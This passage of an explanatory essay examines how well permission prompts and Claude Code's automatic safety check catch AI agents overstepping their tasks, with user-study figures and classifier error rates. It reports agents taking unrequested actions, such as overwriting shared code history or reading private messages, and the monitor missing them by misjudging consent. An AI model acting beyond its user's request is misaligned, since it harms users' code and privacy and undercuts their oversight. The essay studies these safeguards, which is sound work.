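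A better test of permission prompts is whether people notice a dangerous one. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, but this doesn't explain why they refused less often as the prompts accumulated.

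An approval given this freely is weak evidence. If people approve 97% of ordinary commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by only

97 / 86.4 = 1.12.

A designer who counts on this step makes the same mistake as one who assumes that background talk will rarely sound like "right".

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. But users do seem to read some questions, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Asking once about the plan may therefore protect people better than asking 50 times about single commands, although users may reject a plan because it is unhelpful rather than dangerous.

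Yan tested permission designs on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. One group had to allow or deny every action. A second group reviewed only the actions that a model had not already allowed. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

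| Design | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Participant decides on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model checks first | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Participant's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. It isn't clear why they approved more than the other groups. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

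The model in the second design identified all seven unrequested actions as overreach and passed them to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Almost everyone who was asked to let the assistant call the airport and confirm the flight agreed. Yan counted the call as overreach because nobody had requested it, but an assistant does nothing wrong by suggesting a useful call and waiting for an answer. Reading private messages is harder to justify, but between 35% and 74% of those asked approved that too, depending on the design.

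### Automatic checks and their error rates

Since August 2026, new sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code on several plans have used auto mode by default. In this mode, a second model reviews actions that could do damage and blocks those that seem dangerous or outside the user's request. The review has two stages, like Google's wake-word detectors. A fast stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower one rechecks those actions.

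Published error rates for the check vary widely. The first two rows of the table are Anthropic's own results. The third comes from BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarises a test by researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | Not measured |
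| 52 real overeager actions and 10,000 ordinary ones | 17% | 0.4% |
| 253 actions in scenarios with varying degrees of ambiguity | 81% | 19.8% |

The check did worst when requests left the limits unclear. Some of the 81% may also be actions that never went through the check, because auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the user's project without review. The 17% is uncertain too, because it amounts to about nine misses out of 52, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%.

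Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the check correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it took a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. The agent and the check can misjudge the same sentence in the same way. Anthropic tries to make their errors less alike by hiding the agent's explanations from the check, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

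If overeager actions are rare, most of the actions the check blocks may be harmless, just as most activations can be false in a home where people seldom use the speaker. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 actions are overeager. At the rates in the second row, the check would stop 8.3 of them and about 40 harmless ones, so only 17% of its blocks would be justified. The mistaken blocks are less disruptive than they would be in a system that stopped work after every block, because Claude usually finds another way to continue.

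Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. People who choose auto mode may do different work, so its check may not explain the whole difference. But the difference is consistent with the experiment's finding that a typical user clicking through prompts is a weaker safeguard than auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

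### What would an hourly error rate count?

False activations per hour is a useful measure for smart speakers because they don't control how much sound they hear in an hour, so an hour of television is the same test for every device. An AI agent, however, largely sets its own pace. One agent may take ten actions in an hour and another a thousand, and a user can run several at once. Counting errors per hour would make a fast agent look worse than a slow one that made the same mistakes in the same work.

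Researchers have used several other units:

| Unit | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The check blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions | Long tasks contain many more chances to go wrong |
| Task | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 exceeded 27.7% of tasks | Depends on the length and difficulty of the tasks |
| Suggestion | 22.9% of *PRISM*'s suggestions were false alarms | Depends on how often people want help |
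| Turn | Gemini 3 Flash made a proposal in 19.1% of turns | A turn has no fixed length |

The last example is from *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), in which simulated users accepted 67.1% of the proposals. Rejected proposals therefore occurred in

0.191 × (1 − 0.671) = 6.3% of turns.

That is the same result as a false-alarm rate of 32.9% per suggestion, and a reader who saw only one number could easily be misled. *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (2025), a survey of assistants that guide people through physical tasks, does not put results from different studies in one table, because their datasets differ too much.

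An hourly rate, like the one used for wake-word detectors, would work well for an assistant that watches all day. Counting unwanted interruptions per hour of ordinary use would let a buyer compare a proactive assistant with a smart speaker. For an agent carrying out a task, a rate per task is probably better, as long as the test also states how many actions the tasks usually take. The test would also need a counterpart to missed activations, such as the share of authorised work left undone, since an agent that does nothing never exceeds its task.

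A count of agents' errors would also need some measure of severity, because deleting a scratch file and deleting a database would each count as one error. In its review of flagged sessions, Anthropic had a model rate the harm from 0 to 10 and separately rate how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Wake-word researchers mostly don't need such a scale, since false activations differ little in severity until the assistant acts on them.

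The hardest part is deciding what counts as an error. Dubois and colleagues could search subtitles for the wake word to identify false activations. Qu and colleagues could count overeager actions because they had written down beforehand what each agent was forbidden to do, but people seldom do this when they ask an agent to tidy a folder.
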